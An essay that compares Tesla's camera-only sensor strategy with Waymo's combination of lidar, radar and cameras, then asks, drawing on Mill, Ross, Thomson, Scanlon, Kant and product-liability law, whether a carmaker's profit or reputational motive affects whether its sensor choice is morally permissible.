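# Safety, motive and reputation in the choice of sensors for self-driving cars

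## The choice of sensors and the question it raises

Fully and partly self-driving cars need sensors to detect the road and everything on it, but the companies that build these cars disagree about which sensors are necessary. Tesla, the electric-car maker run by Elon Musk, relies on cameras and software. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, combines cameras with radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Both companies argue for their choice publicly to customers, investors and regulators. A company's public sensor strategy is the set of sensors it puts on its vehicles, together with the reasons it gives publicly for choosing them.

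A strategy of this kind puts pedestrians and other drivers at risk without their agreement. It also earns or saves money, and it ties the reputations of executives and engineers to a prediction that may turn out wrong. Some people think that whether the choice is right depends only on its safety. Others think that a choice made for profit or standing is ethically different from the same choice made for safety. On a third view, the company's motive does not affect whether the choice is right, but it gives everyone else a reason to doubt what the company says about it. How much this disagreement matters depends on what a car loses without a sensor.

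### What each sensor measures and where it fails

A camera captures more detail than any other sensor on the car, and only a camera picks up colour and writing, so every design needs cameras to read traffic lights and signs. But a camera sends out no light of its own. Miller notes in *Seeing Like a Sedan*, a history of the sensor dispute, that low sun or oncoming headlights can blind it, and that at night it struggles to detect anything that reflects little light, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes. A camera also does not measure distance, so software has to infer it by comparing images from two cameras mounted apart, comparing successive frames as the car moves, or learning from many images how big things look at different distances. The learned method can go wrong because a child at 25 metres fills about the same patch of the image as an adult at 50. Leaf Jiang, whose start-up sells a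 rival kind of camera system, gave this example in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*.

Lidar fires laser pulses and times their echoes. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so an echo that returns after 400 billionths of a second has travelled about 120 metres, to an object 60 metres away and back. Many such measurements make up a three-dimensional picture called a point cloud. Because lidar supplies its own light, it works in complete darkness. It also registers a fallen tree or an oddly shaped truck as a solid object even if the software cannot classify it. For years its worst defect was its high price. It also cannot detect colour, and rain, snow and fog scatter its pulses. Very reflective signs can distort the point cloud, a fault that Waymo (2026) reports having redesigned its newest lidar to avoid.

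Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog, dust and rain that would stop a laser. The change in their frequency when they return also gives an object's speed immediately, whereas a camera needs several frames to estimate it. Waymo (2020) described instant speed measurement in bad weather as radar's particular contribution. Ordinary car radar has low resolution, so it can detect something metallic ahead but can't show its shape clearly. Newer imaging radars return much denser pictures, a difference that matters a good deal to Tesla's case. Ultrasonic sensors, which time echoes of sound, cover only the area close to the car and mostly help with parking.

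### Redundancy and fusion

These sensors fail in different conditions, so engineers can use one to cover for another. Redundancy means having a second, different way to do a safety task when the first fails. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, takes this idea furthest in its robotaxi platform. According to Miller, the platform's cameras can drive the car alone, and so can its lidar and radar together. Sensor fusion means combining readings from different kinds of sensor into one picture of the road.

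Carrying many sensors does not by itself produce fusion. In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered a prize for a vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert unaided. The most successful entrant, Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm, carried cameras, lidar and radar and managed 7.4 miles. The next year Stanford University's Stanley finished a 132-mile course with the same kinds of sensor. Miller credits software that merged the readings into a consistent model, so that radar could still register metal obstacles when dust hid them from the camera and the lidar. (Sandstorm's run ended with its undercarriage stuck on a rock, which is not obviously a failure of fusion.)

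Tesla's main public argument is about the arithmetic of sensor fusion. In an invented example, a camera system puts a stopped car 60 metres ahead, with a typical error of 6 metres, and radar puts it at 54, with a typical error of 2. The standard method combines the two readings rather than choosing between them. It weights each by the inverse of its squared error, so radar counts nine times as much as the camera. The combined estimate is 54.6 metres with a typical error of 1.9, slightly better than radar alone and far better than the camera alone.

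Averaging the readings of two sensors works only if both are measuring the same object and their errors are independent. If radar detects something solid and the camera shows an empty road, an average is meaningless, and the software has to decide whether anything is there. Braking for an obstacle that isn't there is dangerous on a fast road, and so is driving into a real one. Marc Pollefeys of ETH Zurich, who has worked on camera-based driving, told IEEE Spectrum that three different sensors are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake at once. That is true when the sensors fail for different reasons, but heavy snow degrades cameras and lidar at the same time.

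### Whether a human can take over

How much a gap in the sensors matters depends on who is driving. Driver assistance systems steer and brake, but a human must supervise and take over when needed. Automated driving systems do all the driving in their permitted conditions, with no human supervising from the driver's seat. Tesla's Autopilot and its Full Self-Driving package, as sold to car owners, are both driver assistance, despite the second name, to which Tesla has since added the word "Supervised". According to Pollefeys, a braking system that backs up a human driver can be acceptable even if it misses an occasional pedestrian, while a system in full control has a margin for error of fractions of a percent.

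In driver assistance, the human driver provides the redundancy, but imperfectly, because glare and fog impair the driver's eyes as well as the cameras, and drivers stop paying attention. Miller recalls two fatal crashes in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, in which Teslas on Autopilot ran into the sides of white trucks crossing the highway. He counts them against relying on vision, but both happened before Tesla began removing radar from its cars, so they are little evidence of what removing it did. They do show that a supervising driver may add little protection.

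When a sensor misses something in automated driving, nobody is there to catch it. Either another sensor must pick it up, or the software must detect that the sensors' view has become too poor (degradation detection) and stop the car. Even a well-equipped car sometimes has to stop. Miller describes a Waymo in dense San Francisco fog that found a safe place to pull over and ended the trip.

### Tesla's road to cameras alone

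Tesla used to advertise the redundancy it now rejects. In 2016 it introduced hardware that it said would suffice for full self-driving. Its website, in a passage reposted by the security equipment site IPVM, promised a forward radar that would supply data "on a redundant wavelength" and see through heavy rain, fog and dust. The plan never included lidar, which Musk called "a fool's errand" at an investor event in April 2019, saying that anyone relying on it was doomed.

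Tesla says it next removed radar, from the Model 3 and Model Y in 2021 and from the Model S and Model X in 2022. In October 2022 it announced that it would drop ultrasonic sensors as well. Customers lost features because of these changes, at least for a time. Electrek (2022), a news site about electric vehicles, reported that Tesla had capped automatic steering at 75 miles an hour in cars without radar until May 2022. Tesla replied, as Thubron reports in *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles*, that the camera-only Model 3 and Model Y had matched or exceeded the active-safety results of the cars with radar.

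Until 2025 all of this concerned driver assistance. In June of that year Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, with Model Y cars and an employee in the passenger seat. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service there with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors and, in Miller's description, sees the road only through eight cameras. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, opened an audit the same day. In its notice of the audit, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency refers to "a small number" of cars in service and estimates the whole population at 1,000. ABC News, in *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles* (2026), conflated the two figures and put about 1,000 cars in Austin. The audit concerns how Tesla certified that the car meets federal standards,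 including whether it treated some of them as inapplicable, and does not test the cameras.

Miller also reports that Tesla quietly put a high-resolution radar back into its cars in late 2023. That is hard to reconcile with what Musk wrote in August 2025. According to Teslarati, Uber's chief executive had said he thought cameras, radar and lidar together were the right solution, though he could be proven wrong. Musk replied that lidar and radar reduce safety through "sensor contention", and asked "which one wins?" if they disagree with the cameras. He added that Tesla had turned its radars off to make the cars safer.

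This argument has some merit. A radar that reports objects that aren't there does harm if the software cannot tell when to discount it, and Fred Lambert, the editor of Electrek and a persistent critic of Musk, grants that badly fused data adds noise. But the harm depends on the quality of the radar and the fusion, and Musk once treated the question that way. In Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025), Lambert published private messages from May 2021 in which Musk wrote that vision with high-resolution radar would beat vision alone, and that no such radar existed. Waymo now uses six imaging radars on each car. Even if the radar Tesla removed made its cars less safe, that would not show that every second sensor does.

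The best case for Tesla's choice came from Andrej Karpathy, who led its AI work until 2022. A few months after leaving, he argued in an interview, transcribed as Lex Friedman Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy*, that people see the benefits of an added sensor but overlook the expense and work it brings. The company has to buy the sensor and write its firmware, and a shortage can delay production. Suppliers change the part, so the training data ends up with readings from several versions, each with its own quirks. All of this draws engineers away from vision, the sensor that carries the most information. He said a sensor therefore has to be extremely useful to justify including it, and that when Tesla compared results with and without radar, "the delta was not massive".

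This is a safety argument as well as a cost argument. If a team has a fixed number of hours, and an hour spent on cameras prevents more crashes than an hour spent on radar, then dropping radar makes the car safer. But that premise is empirical, and it rests on Tesla's own tests of the radar it had at the time. Karpathy had been more emphatic in 2021, when he told a conference that the vision-only system significantly outperformed the older combination. He also said in the interview that other companies would probably drop lidar, though Waymo, at least, has not.

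Tesla has two further reasons. One is that people drive with their eyes and a brain, on roads built for eyes, so cameras and a neural network should be enough. Miller objects that drivers also hear sirens and feel the tyres lose grip, and that human eyes still do better than cameras in low light. Driving as people do is also a low bar, since human driving kills more than a million people a year. The other reason is data. Kilian Weinberger, who works on computer vision at Cornell University, told IEEE Spectrum that cameras are cheap enough to go into every car Tesla sells, and each car can then collect video for training. Karpathy thought that having such a fleet mattered far more than having lidar.

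### Waymo's case for overlap

Google's project used lidar, radar and cameras from its start in 2009, and Waymo, which became a separate company in 2016, has kept all three. Its fifth-generation system of 2020 had 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars. The sixth, announced in August 2024 (Waymo, 2024), has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, which reduces the total from 40 to 23. Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver* reported the start of driverless operation with the new system in February 2026.

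Waymo reasons that each kind of sensor should cover most of what the others cover, all around the car, so that the car can still see if it loses one. When dirt or weather limits a camera, lidar and radar still detect the car's surroundings. Short-range lidars measure the exact distance to objects the cameras show, which matters when a cyclist is centimetres from the car or someone opens a door. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, called the extra sensors "an additional safety net" in an interview with Mathews (2025, *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*). He had just shown an audience videos in which lidar detected people about to step into the road earlier than the cameras did.

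The videos show that such cases happen, but Waymo picked them, and they don't show how often lidar makes the difference or what a company that had spent a decade on cameras alone would have seen in the same footage. Thirumalai declined to say whether camera-only cars were safe enough for public roads, and said that no comparable safety figures existed to settle it. The cut from 40 sensors to 23 also brings Waymo closer to Karpathy's position than the public quarrel suggests. Sharper cameras let Waymo remove more than half of its cameras, and it evidently agrees that each sensor must be worth including. The two companies disagree about whether any lidar or radar is.

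### What the sensors cost

Both companies openly cite cost. Musk has called lidar both expensive and unnecessary, and Waymo advertises its sixth-generation system as much cheaper than the fifth. But the price of lidar, on which Tesla built its case, has fallen sharply. Miller puts the price of an early automotive lidar in 2007 at more than $75,000. Reuters' *Tesla, Rivals Joust Over How to Put Self-Driving Cars on the Road* (2016) put the price at about $8,000 by October 2016, when Tesla settled on cameras and radar.

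The most reliable current figure for the price of lidar comes from the accounts of Hesai, a Chinese manufacturer that sells it in bulk. *内幕消息截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (Hesai, 2026) reports third-quarter lidar product revenue of $145.2 million on 729,673 units, or about $199 each. The average a year earlier was about $250, calculated from Hesai (2025). These averages cover both car and robot lidars and are not list prices, and a long-range unit for a robotaxi may cost far more. Waymo builds its own lidar and says only that the cost has fallen.

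Only rough estimates exist for the cost of whole sensor sets. Contrary Research's *Cameras Versus Lidar in Austin* (2025), from the research arm of a venture-capital firm, repeats 2024 figures of $400 for a Tesla and $12,700 for a fifth-generation Waymo, which are out of date for Waymo at least. A carmaker that put one $200 lidar on each of 500,000 cars would still spend $100 million, before any of the costs on Karpathy's list. Cost is still a reason to leave lidar out, but a much weaker one than it was in 2016.

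### Four things to judge

Someone who says Tesla was wrong to drop radar could be judging the car, the decision, Musk and his engineers, or what they told the public. Motive matters differently to each of these judgments.

A car's design consists of its sensors, its software and the conditions in which it drives. If two firms build the same camera-only car, one to save money and the other because its engineers believe that a single kind of sensor makes for better software, both cars will miss the same pedestrian in the same glare. Greed may well lead a firm to a worse design, but a tester can find the defect by examining the car, without knowing the firm's motive.

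Hardly anyone denies that motive matters when we praise or blame the people who chose a car's sensors. We would judge an executive who removed radar in the honest belief that it caused crashes differently from one who removed it to hit a production target, even if the cars and the evidence were identical.

What a speaker stands to gain from a public claim about lidar may affect whether the speaker is sincere and how much listeners should trust the claim, but it does not affect whether lidar reduces safety. This applies to Waymo, which has an interest in defending lidar, as much as to Tesla.

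The real disagreement is about the decision to adopt the design. People make that decision at a particular time with the evidence they have, so it can be bad even if the design turns out well, as when a firm drops a sensor without testing and gets lucky. Judging the decision means asking whether it was permissible for the firm to put that car on public roads, given the risk to others and what the firm knew. One can ask that without mentioning profit or reputation, but moral philosophers disagree about whether the answer is complete without them.

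## The view that motive does not matter to whether the choice is right

Some philosophers hold that a firm's motive for choosing its sensors does not affect whether the choice was permissible. On this view, permissibility depends on the danger the car poses, what the firm knew about that danger, and how strong the reasons were for building the car that way rather than another.

### The act and the person who does it

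The classic statement of this view is in John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863). Mill wrote that a motive that makes no difference to the act makes none to its morality, though it makes a great difference to what we think of the person. In his example, a man who saves someone from drowning does the right thing whether he acts from duty or hopes for a reward. Mill thought that people do ninety-nine hundredths of what they do from motives other than duty, and rightly, as long as duty does not forbid the act. On this view, a carmaker can act rightly in selling better brakes for profit.

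A clergyman, J. Llewelyn Davies, objected with the case of a tyrant who pulls his enemy out of the sea in order to torture him. Mill replied that this rescue differs from others in more than motive, because it is the first step of a longer and far worse act. He distinguished motive, the feeling that makes someone want to act, from intention, what the person sets out to do, and held that the morality of an act depends entirely on the intention. Suppose two carmakers each put a camera in the cabin to check that the driver is paying attention, and one of them plans to sell the recordings. They are doing different things, and Mill could condemn the one that plans to sell without considering its motive. If neither plans to sell recordings, and one wants to protect drivers while the other wants to please insurers, they are doing the same thing.

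The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, went further and argued that intention does not matter to permissibility either. She imagines Alfred, who wants his sick wife to die sooner and buys what he thinks is poison to give her. Unknown to him, it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson says that he may surely give it to her, since she needs it to live. He would be gravely at fault for giving it with that intention, but fault is separate from permissibility. An executive who mistakenly concludes, after careful study, that radar causes crashes may wrong other road users by removing it and still not deserve blame. One who removes a useless radar for the sake of a bonus, without caring whether it works, deserves blame even though the removal harms nobody.

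On this view, acting for the sake of reputation, like acting for money, does not make a right choice wrong. The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross (1939), in *The General Nature of What Is Right*, considered a man who pays his debts for selfish reasons and tells the truth only to keep his reputation for honesty. Ross agreed that such a man has not done his whole duty, but held that he has still done what duty required in paying his debts and telling the truth, "as it were by accident". The duty he has neglected is that of cultivating a better motive. Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn’ts*, gives a starker case, a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture only for the good publicity. The tyrant still does what morality demands. If a company keeps lidar on its cars only because dropping it would look reckless, pedestrians get the same protection as they would from a company that cared about them.

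### What someone deciding has to look at

Separating these two kinds of judgement does not prove that motive belongs only to the judgement of persons. Thomson argues for that conclusion with the case of a pilot whose country is at war with a villainous enemy. His superiors have ordered him to bomb a town that has a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and he asks for advice on whether he may do it. The doctrine of double effect, an old principle in ethics, permits causing harm as a foreseen side effect of a sufficiently good aim, but not as a means. An adviser who accepted the doctrine would have to tell the pilot that he may drop the bombs if he would be aiming at the factory, but not if he would be aiming at the children to terrorise the enemy into surrender. The same bombs would fall on the same buildings either way. Thomson found it very odd to suppose that the pilot should settle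 the question by "looking inward" at his own intention.

It would be just as odd if an engineering manager asked her colleagues whether the company may ship a car without radar, and they told her that it may if she wants to stop the car braking for things that aren't there, but not if she wants to improve the quarterly results. She would rightly think they had misunderstood her, because she wanted to know how often radar causes false braking and how many obstacles the cameras miss in fog.

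Ross had noticed the same thing about his own deliberation. When he tried to work out his duty, he considered how each possible act would affect people and whether it would keep a promise, not the motive from which he would do it. He also argued that someone who sincerely asks what her duty is intends to do whatever the answer turns out to be, because it is her duty. Her motive will be the same whichever option she concludes is her duty, so it cannot be what makes one option right and the others wrong.

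Ross still thought it wise to examine one's motives before accepting an attractive proposal, because desire can stop people from asking what their duty is, or lead them to convince themselves that the pleasant course is their duty. But in his view, finding that you wanted to do something for a poor reason has no tendency to show that doing it is not your duty, "any more than it has any tendency to show that it is".

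If all this is correct, we need to explain why so many people feel that motive does make an act wrong. T. M. Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, offers an explanation based on two uses of the same moral principle. In the deliberative use, a person asks before acting which considerations count for and against an act and whether it is permissible. In the critical use, people ask afterwards whether someone took the right considerations into account in the right way. Cavanaugh (2014), in *Double-effect Reasoning Defended*, an article against Scanlon, notes that the critical use is narrower than a judgement of character because it assesses only one piece of decision making. A critic can therefore say that a company decided badly about radar without saying that its executives are bad people.

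In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon had already given the example of someone who breaks a promise because breaking it is more profitable. Afterwards, we can correctly say that this person's mistake was to treat their own gain as a good enough reason. But if they had asked beforehand why they shouldn't take the profitable course, the answer would have been that they had promised, not that they would be aiming at a profit. People who think the profit motive made the act wrong have mistaken a correct criticism of the person's reasoning for the explanation of why the promise had to be kept.

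Liao (2012), in *Intentions and Moral Permissibility*, argues that the cases Thomson, Scanlon and Frances Kamm use contain confounding factors, and that intentions can matter to permissibility in cases without them. Alfred's case does look special, because his wife will die without the medicine and it is hard to see what intention could outweigh that. Nobody's life depends in that way on a car having no radar. But Moschella, who defends double effect, reports that her opponent Steinhoff compared cases that differ only in the agent's intention and saw no difference in permissibility, which is some evidence that motive does not matter. Double effect also fits the choice of sensors poorly. It forbids harm that someone uses as a means, and a carmaker at most foresees that some pedestrians will die, since its plan does not need their deaths to work.

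### Whether a duty can include a motive

Ross's best-known argument starts from the principle that people can only have a duty to do what they are able to do. He set it out in the first chapter of *The Right and the Good* (1930), which Crisp reprints with a commentary in *The Right and the Morally Good*. I can make it more likely that I will have a certain motive in future by directing my attention or acting in suitable ways, but nobody can produce a motive at a moment's notice, so a duty that falls due today can only be a duty to act. A debtor whose only motive is fear of a lawsuit therefore has a duty to pay, but cannot have a duty to pay from a sense of justice.

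Crisp sees a gap in this. Some people already have the good motive, and nothing in the principle rules out a duty to act from it. Ross dealt with that case in 1939. Suppose that I want to help one person and to injure another, and each wish points to a different act. I ought to do the helpful act, but what makes it my duty is that I think it will help, not that I would be acting from affection. (He also had a logical argument that duty cannot require us to act from the sense of duty itself. He conceded in 1930 that it leaves other motives untouched, and the motive that critics of carmakers ask for is concern for safety.)

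In a later version of his argument, Scanlon says that questions of permissibility apply only to alternatives a person can choose between, and that people cannot choose what to see as a reason. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, replies that someone who thinks two aims equally reasonable can surely pick one of them. Cavanaugh replies that moral standards should fit normally competent people, who can see the right reasons and act on them.

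The argument from choice, that nobody can be required to have a particular motive, is much weaker for companies than for individuals. Neither Ross nor Scanlon had companies in view. A board cannot quickly make its engineers care about pedestrians, but it can tell them to leave cost out of a decision about sensors, and it can stop tying their bonuses to the result. It therefore has a good deal of control over the considerations that move the company. Ross could accommodate this, since he believed in a duty to cultivate good motives. A board that rewards the wrong things would be breaking a duty of that kind, though the sensors it ends up with might still be acceptable.

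Markoc, who worked with Scanlon at Harvard, is harsher in a doctoral thesis on the subject. He finds flaws both in the argument that people cannot choose their intentions and in the argument that it is odd to consult them. He thinks the strongest evidence that intentions are irrelevant is that attempts to show they matter have failed. If he is right, support for the view depends on how strong the objections to its rivals are.

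### Two firms with the same car

Two hypothetical carmakers, Ash and Birch, sell identical driver assistance systems with automatic emergency braking. Both have left out a $200 lidar after running the same test, in which a dummy in dark clothes crosses an unlit road. The car stops in time in 90 runs out of 100 without the lidar and in 97 with it. Each firm fits the braking as standard on its cheapest model, charges the same price, and sells 100,000 cars. Ash left out the lidar to save $20 million, while Birch did so to make emergency braking cheap enough to give to every buyer, including people who would never have paid extra for it.

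Anyone who thinks motive is irrelevant to permissibility has to judge Ash and Birch alike, because their cars are equally safe for pedestrians. Whether seven more stops in a hundred are worth $200 a car is a hard question, but it is the same question for both firms. If the firms owed pedestrians the lidar, Birch wronged them too, even though its reason was kinder. If they did not owe it, Ash was permitted to leave it out, however little we admire the people who made the decision.

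Birch's reason is still a real point in favour of leaving out the lidar, since decent braking on every car may save more lives than excellent braking on a few. But it applies equally to Ash's cars, even if nobody at Ash cared. Scanlon treats wartime bombing in this way, arguing that a raid that destroys a munitions plant and also demoralises the population is permissible exactly when it would be permissible as a raid on the plant alone. Ash's choice can likewise have a sufficient justification that Ash did not act on. If the only reason to leave out the lidar were Ash's $20 million, and that did not justify the extra risk, the choice would be wrong because it lacked a justification, not because Ash was greedy.

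The example works only if the two firms differ in motive alone. If Birch's braking reached another 50,000 drivers because Birch cut its price and Ash did not, the firms would have acted differently, with different effects, and we could judge them differently. Motives also tend to lead to such differences later. A firm that left out lidar to save money may also skimp on the next software fix. According to Lillehammer, Scanlon grants that intentions have "predictive significance" because they affect what an action is likely to lead to. The likely consequences then count against the act, but the intention itself does not.

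A second concession concerns what companies tell the public. Sometimes people deal with others only because they believe that certain reasons move them. In Scanlon's example, I describe my campaign strategy to a close friend who, unknown to me, intends to run for the same post. It is wrong of her to let me go on because she is taking advantage of my false belief. Ash would wrong its customers in the same way if it falsely told them that it had left out the lidar for safety, and they trusted the car for that reason. A public sensor strategy includes the reasons a company gives, so even on this view it can be wrong partly because the company lied about its motive. The lie would not itself make the car more dangerous, though it might make drivers less careful.

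Lillehammer thinks these concessions don't go far enough. He describes someone who, purely to humiliate a person, reveals an embarrassing truth about them in front of their friends. He argues that the act is wrong because of the reason behind it, and that no deeper explanation is needed. He may well be right about humiliation, since the reason is part of what makes the act a humiliation. But leaving a lidar off a car is the same omission whether the firm does it out of greed, out of generosity or by oversight.

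### Arguments whose authors stand to gain

Logicians similarly separate an argument from the person who makes it. Rejecting an argument because its author would gain if we accepted it is a fallacy, usually called the circumstantial *ad hominem*. A dentist who recommends a filling earns money from it, but the tooth may still be decayed. In the dispute over lidar, both sides commit this fallacy when they answer a technical claim by pointing to the other side's business model.

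The fallacy concerns arguments, whose premises and steps anyone can inspect. Accepting testimony means relying on the person who gives it, so it is not a fallacy to ask what that person stands to gain. Karpathy's claim that every added sensor draws engineers away from vision is part of an argument, and an engineer at a rival company could assess it without knowing who Karpathy used to work for. His remark that Tesla's results with and without radar differed little is testimony about tests that he saw and his listeners did not. The point from logic therefore supports the view only where the reasons and evidence are open to everyone.

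### The legal test for a defective design

American product law shows that people can judge a design without settling why a company chose it. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts may adopt or decline. Under section 2(b) of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks of harm, and if leaving out that alternative made the product not reasonably safe.

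Someone suing Ash under this test would have to show that adding the lidar was a reasonable alternative when Ash sold the car. They would need evidence of what it cost, how well it worked and how many injuries it would have prevented. An internal email celebrating the $20 million saving could help show that Ash knew of the lidar and could afford it, but it would not make the design more defective, and the same design would be just as defective in Birch's car. Some American courts instead ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, which does not depend on the seller's motive either. Motive mostly matters later, if a court considers punitive damages.

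This is only modest support for a moral conclusion. Motives are hard to prove, so a legal system might sensibly leave them out of the test for defects even if they mattered morally. Claimants can also discover facts that ordinary critics of a company cannot, because a claimant can ask the court to make the company hand over its documents and test data.

### When only the firm has the facts

The verdict on Ash and Birch was easy to reach because the example included the test results. Outsiders have no such results for Tesla's cars with and without radar, only Tesla's statement that its camera-only cars matched or exceeded the older ones on active safety, and Karpathy's recollection. Thomson would tell them to look at the facts rather than the company's state of mind, but they can see only the facts the company chose to release. The company's motive may have influenced which tests it ran, in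 what weather, and when it decided that it had tested enough.

Those who hold the view can answer that this is a problem about knowledge and does not change what makes a choice right. A patient who learns that her surgeon earns a fee for each operation has good reason to get a second opinion, but the second surgeon will base that opinion on her knee, not on the first surgeon's finances. Even if we knew for certain that Ash was greedy and Birch was kind, we would still not know how many pedestrians either car fails to detect. Sincere engineers also make mistakes, and Karpathy may have believed what he said about radar.

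They can also point out that testing a car, publishing the results and selling the car on thin evidence are all things a firm does, and that each can be right or wrong whatever the motive. Suppose Ash tested only on dry nights because it was afraid the car would do badly in rain. Selling the car would be wrong because the evidence would be too weak to justify putting it on the road, and it would be just as wrong if the engineers had forgotten about rain.

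This argument defends the view well as an account of what makes a choice permissible. It is less help to a regulator, a buyer or a pedestrian in Austin, who has to decide how far to trust a car before anyone independent has tested it. Until the company releases the decisive figures, people who hold this view cannot tell whether the camera-only choice is wrong, although they can say what would make it wrong.

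## The view that motive changes the ethical character of the choice

Ash and Birch leave the same $200 lidar out of the same car, yet many people would think worse of Ash's decision than of Birch's. Some philosophers defend that reaction. The more modest of them claim that a firm deserves no moral credit for doing the right thing for money or standing. Others make the stronger claim that a firm's reason for a choice can make it wrong, even if the same choice would have been permissible for another reason.

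### Right acts that earn no credit

The claim about credit goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as an experienced buyer. His customers get honest service, but we cannot infer that he acts on a principle of honesty, because honesty is also in his interest, since a shop known for cheating children would lose trade. Kant concludes that the shopkeeper acts in accordance with duty but not from duty, and that only acts done from duty have moral worth.

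A robotaxi company is in the shopkeeper's position if it puts a lidar on the roof of every car because its surveys found that passengers trust a car more when they can see one. On Kant's account, the company has done what it should but deserves no moral praise for it.

Mill and Ross could accept all of this, but Kant had a further worry. He wrote in the preface that conduct which matches the moral law without being done for its sake does so only by chance, and precariously. Passengers can see a roof lidar, but they never notice the software that detects degradation. If the robotaxi company can afford only one of them and wants to look safe, it will buy the lidar, even if its engineers think the software would prevent more crashes.

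In that case, though, the company has built a different car from the one a more caring company would have built, and a tester could find the difference. The example shows that a motive tends to affect what a company does, which people who think motive is irrelevant to permissibility already accept. To refute them, someone has to find a case in which the motive itself makes an otherwise permissible act wrong.

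### Motives that make an act wrong

In *Motive and Rightness*, the first book-length treatment of the question, Sverdlik (2011) argues that at least one action would be permissible from one motive and wrong from another, because of the difference in motive. This thesis, which he calls Motives Matter, does not require motives to matter always, or even usually. By a motive he means the ultimate desire that explains the action. If a firm drops radar to cut costs, and cuts costs to raise profits, its motive is profit.

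His main example is refusing to shake someone's hand. People may decline a handshake because they have a cold or dislike being touched. If someone declines because of the other person's race, the refusal seems wrong, though an onlooker would see the same gesture. In a review also titled *Motive and Rightness*, Pendergraft agrees, and thinks the refusal would be wrong even if the person refusing was mistaken about the other's race.

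Sverdlik explains such cases by their consequences. He argues that a motive has no value in itself but can be bad because it affects how someone carries out an act or how other people respond to it. Suppose the email in which Ash celebrated saving $20 million becomes public. A family whose child was hit on an unlit road would learn that Ash was pleased about the savings. If Birch's motive became public, its customers and victims would learn that it wanted to put emergency braking in every car. The news about Ash would hurt people in a way that the news about Birch would not, so Ash's decision would have worse effects even though the cars are identical.

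On this explanation, a motive that stays perfectly hidden cannot make an act wrong, because it has no such effects. Sverdlik acknowledges that this is awkward. Whether Ash acted wrongly would depend partly on how well it keeps its internal email private. Pendergraft does not think this is a serious problem, because few motives are perfectly concealed. That is a fair point about handshakes, but companies routinely keep their deliberations private, so concealed motives may be the normal case for them.

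A second difficulty is that the desire for money, unlike racism, is not always a bad motive. Sverdlik suggests that this desire may make it wrong to have sex that would otherwise be permissible. Pendergraft objects that this somehow combines a neutral motive and a neutral act into a wrong act, and borrows the phrase "moral alchemy" to describe the combination. The same objection applies to the claim that the profit motive made it wrong to drop radar, because nobody thinks that the profit motive makes it wrong to sell good brakes.

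Ross argues that nobody can choose a motive. Sverdlik replies that a person is sometimes aware of two desires and able to let either one guide the action. Such a person can act wrongly from one desire and permissibly from the other.

### Treating safety as a mere cost

Ash's apparent fault may be its lack of concern for the people its cars will hit, and its desire for money may matter only because it crowds out that concern. Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means. One could apply this to risk and say that a firm wrongs pedestrians if it knows its design will kill some of them and counts their deaths only as an expense.

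Suppose that Ash and Birch each estimate that the lidar would prevent one death over the life of their 100,000 cars. Fitting it would cost each firm $20 million. Ash asks its lawyers what it would pay the family, is told $3 million, and leaves the lidar out. Birch instead uses the US Department of Transportation's value for preventing one death, and also leaves the lidar out. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) gives that value as $9.1 million at the time.

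The two methods soon diverge. If the lidar would prevent four deaths, Birch's figure comes to $36.4 million and it fits the lidar, while Ash still expects to pay only $12 million and does not. Ash's method also assigns nothing to a victim whose death would never lead to a claim. American carmakers did something similar in the 1970s and 1980s, when, as Viscusi recounts, they valued lives by what courts awarded in damages. (The best-known dispute over such reasoning, about the Ford Pinto, reached court as *Grimshaw v. Ford*.)

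In the case of one death, however, both firms do the same thing. People who think disregard is a wrong in itself say that Ash has wronged pedestrians by putting them at risk without giving their lives any weight. Scanlon would criticise only Ash's reasoning. It is hard to name anything the pedestrians lose in Ash's case but not in Birch's. Defenders can reply that people can be wronged without losing anything, as when a stranger secretly reads someone's diary. But a respectful person would not read the diary, whereas Ash and Birch act in the same way.

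Sverdlik does not rely on Kant either. In Pendergraft's summary, he argues that the principle about treating people as means cannot keep rightness mostly independent of the agent's state of mind. Under that principle, a surgeon who sees her patients purely as income would wrong each of them by operating, however well she did it. One way to avoid this result is to say that disregard makes an act wrong only when the act puts people at risk without their consent. The surgeon's patients agreed to the operation, whereas pedestrians have not agreed to the risk from self-driving cars. This restriction is plausible, but it makes the wrongness depend largely on consent.

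However that dispute is resolved, weighing safety against cost does not amount to disregard. Birch put a price on preventing a death and gave every life the same weight. Disregard is also different from intending harm. Under the doctrine of double effect, Ash foresees the deaths but does not intend them, since its plan would go better if nobody happened to get hurt and it had no families to pay. That alone does not excuse Ash, because the doctrine also requires a good enough reason for accepting the harm, and a firm that gives the victims' lives no weight has not checked whether it has one.

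### Conscious disregard in court

Under American product law, motive mostly doesn't matter in deciding whether a design is defective, but courts do consider the maker's state of mind when deciding whether to award punitive damages, which are added to compensation for the victim's losses. In Florida, punitive damages require intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The state's statute defines gross negligence as conduct so reckless that it amounts to conscious disregard of, or indifference to, the life or safety of the people exposed to it.

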